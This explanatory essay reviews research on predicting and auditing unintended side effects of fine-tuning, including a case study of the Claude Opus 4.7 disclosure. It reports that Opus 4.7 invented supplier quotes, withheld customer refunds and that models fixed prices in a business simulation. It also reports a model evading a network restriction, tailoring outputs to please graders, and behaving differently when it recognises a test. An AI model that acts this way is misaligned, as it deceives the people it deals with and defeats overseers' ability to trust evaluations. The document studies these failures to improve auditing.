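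The forecasts come from formulas with 80 inputs, such as the length and variety of the passages. The most informative input was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. The further apart these averages were, the less unlearning one set damaged the other.

Su and colleagues fitted three kinds of formula and tested them on a topic held out from the fitting. The best formula in each case explained 58 to 89% of the variation in damage. A developer would have to choose a formula before seeing those results, but picking the one that had done best in earlier cross-validation would still have explained 50 to 87%. Some topics were damaged more than others whichever passages the team removed, so past averages might have predicted much of this variation too, but the comparison includes no frequency baseline like Jin and Ren's.

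For one unlearning method, the text reports rank correlations of at least 0.86 on both models, but a table reports 0.59 for Llama on what appears to be the same test. It is therefore unclear how well the formulas would rank candidate datasets from safest to riskiest.

Other studies also found that similarity to the removed content matters. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of the right answer differed by 10% between the retained facts most similar to the removed ones and those least similar. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern and uses it to protect the model, giving extra weight during unlearning to retained examples close to the removed ones. But Jin and Ren found that similarity predicted almost nothing in ordinary fine-tuning, probably because unlearning targets particular content directly and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

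A forecaster also needs to know the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), the targeted facts with many strong links to other facts were the most likely to survive under one method and the least likely under another.

No published study seems to have tested how well people or current language models can forecast what unlearning will damage. The closest work is a baseline in *Reviving Your MNEME*, in which GPT-4o named the subjects it predicted would be affected.

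### What MNEME's percentages measure

Like other methods that compare a model before and after training, MNEME audits changes rather than forecasting them. It runs about 200 million tokens of general text through the original and changed models and learns a dictionary of around 100,000 features that describes their activations. It then estimates which features have become stronger or weaker. A language model describes each feature in words, and another step turns the descriptions into labels such as "religion".

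The paper's introduction gives accuracies of up to 95% on unlearning, 85% on harmless fine-tuning and 50% on emergent misalignment. The detailed results are different:

| Change to the model | What the tool had to match | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning hazardous knowledge with RMU | Subjects whose test scores fell | 92 to 98% | Much lower |
| Training on insecure code | Subjects whose test scores fell | 92.2% | 46.2% |
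| Training on insecure code | Harmful behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Training on ten examples of total obedience | Harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Training on ordinary instructions | Harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% |

In the first two rows, accuracy measures how closely MNEME's labels match the school and university subjects in which the model got worse. 95% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that MNEME finds 95% of all side effects. In the second row, it found only 63% of the affected subjects.

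The tests in the last three rows probably contained no harmless cases, since their accuracy and F1 scores are consistent only if MNEME never correctly labeled a case harmless. If so, a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%, which makes these results less impressive than they look. GPT-4o's narrow win in the last row is also hard to interpret. It may have drawn on existing knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as the paper suggests, but a test without harmless cases can't show whether it would also raise false alarms.

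### Effects that come from a dataset's statistics

A dataset's subject can be a poor guide to what else fine-tuning on it will change. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets, one at a time, and gave each resulting model ten tests. The original model solved 9.8% of a set of mathematical word problems. This rose to 13.4% after training on arithmetic, but to 14.6% after training on reviews from the Indian online shop Flipkart and 19.2% after training on computer code. Training on mathematics, however, slightly lowered the coding score.

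Krishna and colleagues attribute part of this to answer length. Answers in the arithmetic dataset are very short, while those in the code dataset are about as long as a worked solution to a word problem. A model trained on long answers tends to write longer ones on other tasks too, which leaves more room to work through the steps.

The mix of labels in a test set also affects how much scores change after fine-tuning. The original model correctly sorted 63.6% of Flipkart reviews into positive, neutral and negative. Training on film reviews raised this to 85.6%, and training on detecting toxic text raised it to 83.9%. But about 81% of the reviews are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would score about 81%, and the gains may not reflect better understanding. Training on a test of logical inference cut the score to 5.9%, close to the 4.9% of reviews that are neutral, so the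 model may have been answering "neutral" nearly every time.

Krishna and colleagues tested whether the mix of reviews mattered by raising the share of negative ones in the Flipkart training data to half. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. They also report that accuracy on toxic text rose from 39.1% to 50.1%, but their main results give the starting accuracy as 49.1%, which would make the rise only one percentage point.

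The study explains these effects afterwards but does not forecast them. However, a short script can count labels and measure answer lengths before training, whereas a person or language model reading a hundred rows may not notice either. Adding these statistics to a forecaster's prompt would take almost no effort.

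## Claude Opus 4.7: a side effect found after release

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models and from datasets that researchers chose or built for the purpose. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, is a case from a commercial product, like OpenAI's goblins but more serious. About six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, disclosed that part of Opus 4.7's training had contributed to dishonesty. (A system card is a report on a model's safety and abilities that the developer publishes at release.)

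### What Anthropic disclosed

Some of Claude Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat the model. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left it out of Opus 4.8. The disclosure takes up two short paragraphs in a document of more than 240 pages.

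The misbehaviour appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation made by the company Andon Labs. The model starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes to bargain suppliers down, and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such deception by the newer model, which still fixed prices with competitors, but less often.

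The simulation's instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance can't alone explain what Opus 4.7 did. Some people see the lying as fair play in a game because of that instruction. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same instruction, quoted real prices and paid its refunds, and still earned more than Opus 4.7 in the version where models compete with each other.

Anthropic audited Opus 4.7 before release and described it as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarises the assessment as finding the model more honest than Opus 4.6. Both findings could be right, because a model can become more honest on average but less honest when it bargains.

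Anthropic does not say how it traced the cause, how large the effect was, or whether anyone had forecast it. It also gives no date for the discovery. The public learned the cause after release, but Anthropic's researchers may have suspected it earlier.

### Was the training to blame?

The cleanest test would be to compare two copies of the model trained identically, except that only one received the business training. Anthropic writes that it investigates how different training environments affect alignment. That work may include comparisons like this, but Anthropic doesn't describe any.

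Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 is a poor substitute because so much else changed. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Removing some business training might have contributed to this improvement, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and both behaved deceptively in the simulation. Either they had received similar training or something else can produce the same behaviour. Anthropic says only that the training "contributed", so there may be other causes.

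Some of the deception soon came back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on new business training to keep the model honest, but these results don't show whether Fable 5 had received any.

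### What the removal cost

Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7. The table shows final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7 (dollars) | Opus 4.8 (dollars) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 10,937 | 2,992 | −73% |
| High | 7,971 | 5,787 | −27% |

Some of the losses are what one would expect from dropping this training. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted about twice the price from suppliers that Opus 4.7 negotiated.

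Other failures look unrelated to the removal of the training. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At the Max setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of room and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. The 73% fall therefore probably overstates the effect of removing the training, and even the 27% fall may have other causes.

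In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi suspects that dropping the adversarial training also did harm outside the simulation, by weakening the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In Anthropic's tests of models operating a computer without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7. But in web-browser tests, attacks worked in 62.8% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 78.3% against Opus 4.7. That comparison favours Opus 4.8 because the attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. The suspicion is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

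Dishonesty doesn't guarantee profit either, since Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a later model that set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, so Anthropic had apparently not yet found a way to get the business skills without the lying.

### Would a forecast have caught it?

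This side effect may look more predictable in hindsight than it was. Training a model to bargain and to deal with cheats might well teach it to bluff, and someone who asked what sort of character does well at such tasks could have guessed as much. But the same training could have taught the model to recognise lies without telling any.

Andon Labs had already reported deception by Opus 4.6, so an easier way to forecast Opus 4.7's behavior was to assume it would match its predecessor's. That forecast would have been right, and making it didn't require seeing any training data. The same assumption would have been wrong for Opus 4.8, after Anthropic changed the training.

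A forecaster might not have been able to read the training data in advance. Anthropic refers to training "environments", which usually means simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. A forecaster can read the tasks and scoring rules before such training starts, but the model hasn't yet written the responses that training will reinforce. If lying to a supplier earns a higher score, for example, the lies appear only once the model tries them. The forecasting studies by Ye and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, where the responses exist beforehand, so their results may not apply to this case.

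A developer can still read the model's responses during training. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a language model to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. In roughly one episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what would please a grader, at odds with what the task was meant to achieve. Finding such behaviour during a run lets the developer change the rest of it, though the money already spent can't be recovered.

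An audit of the finished model also has the advantage of measuring the combined result of everything in training. A correct forecast of "more dishonesty" would not have included the size of the increase, or how much money the model would lose to scammers without the training. Anthropic needed both figures to decide whether to keep the training.

### Searching for differences automatically

Audits usually test for problems that somebody has thought of. Auditors can look for others by comparing a model with its earlier version and having a language model describe any differences. MNEME compares the models' internals, while *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares their written answers.

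They first group a large collection of prompts by subject and give every prompt to both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. An invented example of a hypothesis is that the fine-tuned model gives more orders and fewer suggestions.

A second language model then tests the hypothesis on answers to other prompts from the same group. It is given one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other. If the hypothesis is right, the two models' answers should get different scores. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the scores in pairs much as AUROC does, gives the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

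Testing many hypotheses creates false alarms. If two models were identical and the researchers tested 135 hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about seven would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position $k$, that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researchers will tolerate on average, here 5%. That hypothesis and all those before it pass. This invented example has five hypotheses:

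| Position | p-value | Limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, the fourth hypothesis would have passed as well.

To check that the method finds real differences, Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model with a copy told to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the search four times per persona, using prompts about other subjects. In all 144 runs, at least one validated hypothesis described the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. This was a fairly easy test, because a run needed only one match out of 35 to succeed and an explicit instruction probably changes answers more visibly than most fine-tuning does.

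A hypothesis can also pass the statistical test without identifying the main change. Hypotheses that failed to describe the persona usually described a related but vaguer trait, and they still separated the two models' answers with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that succeeded. A developer would therefore have to consider that a result such as "more assertive" could be part of a worse change.

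Results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Pope and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, and separately studied knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model. On prompts about personality and beliefs, about 108 of 135 hypotheses passed for the reasoning model and 41 for the edited one. On prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, the order reversed, and about 25 of 50 passed for the reasoning model and 37 for the edited one.

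They also report that the method finds no spurious differences when the prompts fail to bring out an effect. This avoids false alarms, but the method would also miss the effect. Opus 4.7 lied in long email negotiations, and a search that compares single answers to single prompts could easily have missed those lies.

### Simulating real use

An auditor can better approximate such situations by imitating how people will use the model. OpenAI's Williams and colleagues (2026) try to predict a model's safety by simulating its deployment. This method requires a trained model, but auditors can still use it before release.

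However, the model may recognise the simulation. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be tests, and it easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones. This was harder when the auditor continued a real coding session in a working software environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real sessions from imitations of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

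Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness, behaviour changed only modestly, which is reassuring. But Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused an unethical deal, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty in the simulation. Such a refusal is weak evidence of what the model would do if it expected no penalty.

Asking the fine-tuned model what has changed would take much less work. The insecure-code models rated their own alignment as low, and researchers have since trained other models to report shifts in their alignment after fine-tuning. Auditors could use such reports to decide where to look. The reports would be least trustworthy in a case like Opus 4.7's, where the side effect was dishonesty.

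### Rare and untested behaviours

Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.8 was large. Two investigator models conducted about 2,600 investigations, and the wider assessment took more than a hundred hours of expert time. Even so, an audit on this scale can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share $r$ of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tests is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Monitoring of internal use found Opus 4.8 trying to get around a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its monitored outputs. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, 2,600 random tests would have a 23% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 tests. Auditors improve their odds by choosing situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, but this helps only with behaviours they have thought of, and the others will eventually appear in a product with millions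 of users.

Some gaps in testing are known in advance. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions, and the comparison showed that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would have been desirable. Effects can also be too small to distinguish from noise, as when Chen and colleagues used Petri to compare filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

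An audit also covers only the model that the auditor tested. A company that fine-tunes an audited model once for a hospital and once for a law firm has two new models, and the safety of either may have changed. Side effects depend on the data as well as the model, so a good result for the hospital's version would be limited evidence that the law firm's version is safe. Even retraining on the same data can change the result.

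### Deciding which runs to audit

A company with many fine-tuned models can't have experts spend a hundred hours on each one, but it could use a forecast to decide which ones to audit. The numbers in the following comparison are illustrative.

Suppose a company plans 100 fine-tuning runs, and 20 of them will produce a serious side effect. A full audit costs 10,000 dollars and finds the side effect 80% of the time. A forecast costs 100 dollars per run and flags 15 of the 20 affected runs and 24 of the 80 clean ones. These rates are roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.80, which is about the level of the decomposed forecaster in AlignmentForecastBench. The totals include the cost of side effects that reach customers.

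| Policy | Side effects missed | Total if each miss costs 100,000 dollars | Total if each miss costs 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 20 | 2.00 million | 20.0 million |
| Audit 39 runs at random | 13.8 | 1.77 million | 14.2 million |
| Audit the 39 flagged runs | 8 | 1.20 million | 8.4 million |
| Audit all 100 runs | 4 | 1.40 million | 5.0 million |

The forecast is worth using when a miss costs 100,000 dollars, because it more than halves the number of audits while still covering most of the affected models. When a miss costs a million dollars, the company should audit every model. With these numbers, the two policies break even at 150,000 dollars per miss.

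The same reasoning gives a rule for a single run. If $p$ is the probability of a side effect, $d$ the chance that an audit finds it, $L$ the cost of a miss and $A$ the cost of the audit, then the audit pays for itself when

$$p > \frac{A}{dL}$$

If a miss costs 100,000 dollars, the threshold is 10,000/(0.8 × 100,000), or 12.5%. The flagged runs are above it, with side effects in 15 of 39 (38%), and the other runs are below it, with side effects in 5 of 61 (8%). The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

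The comparison assumes that the audit is equally good at finding side effects the forecaster flags and those it misses. But auditors might find a flagged effect more easily because they know to look for it, and they may not test for effects that no forecaster foresees.

A missed side effect in a flagship model such as Opus 4.7 can reach so many users that even a very low forecast risk would not justify skipping the audit. But a forecast could have helped Anthropic decide what to test. For example, a warning that business training might encourage lying would have been a good reason to devote more of the audit to negotiations.
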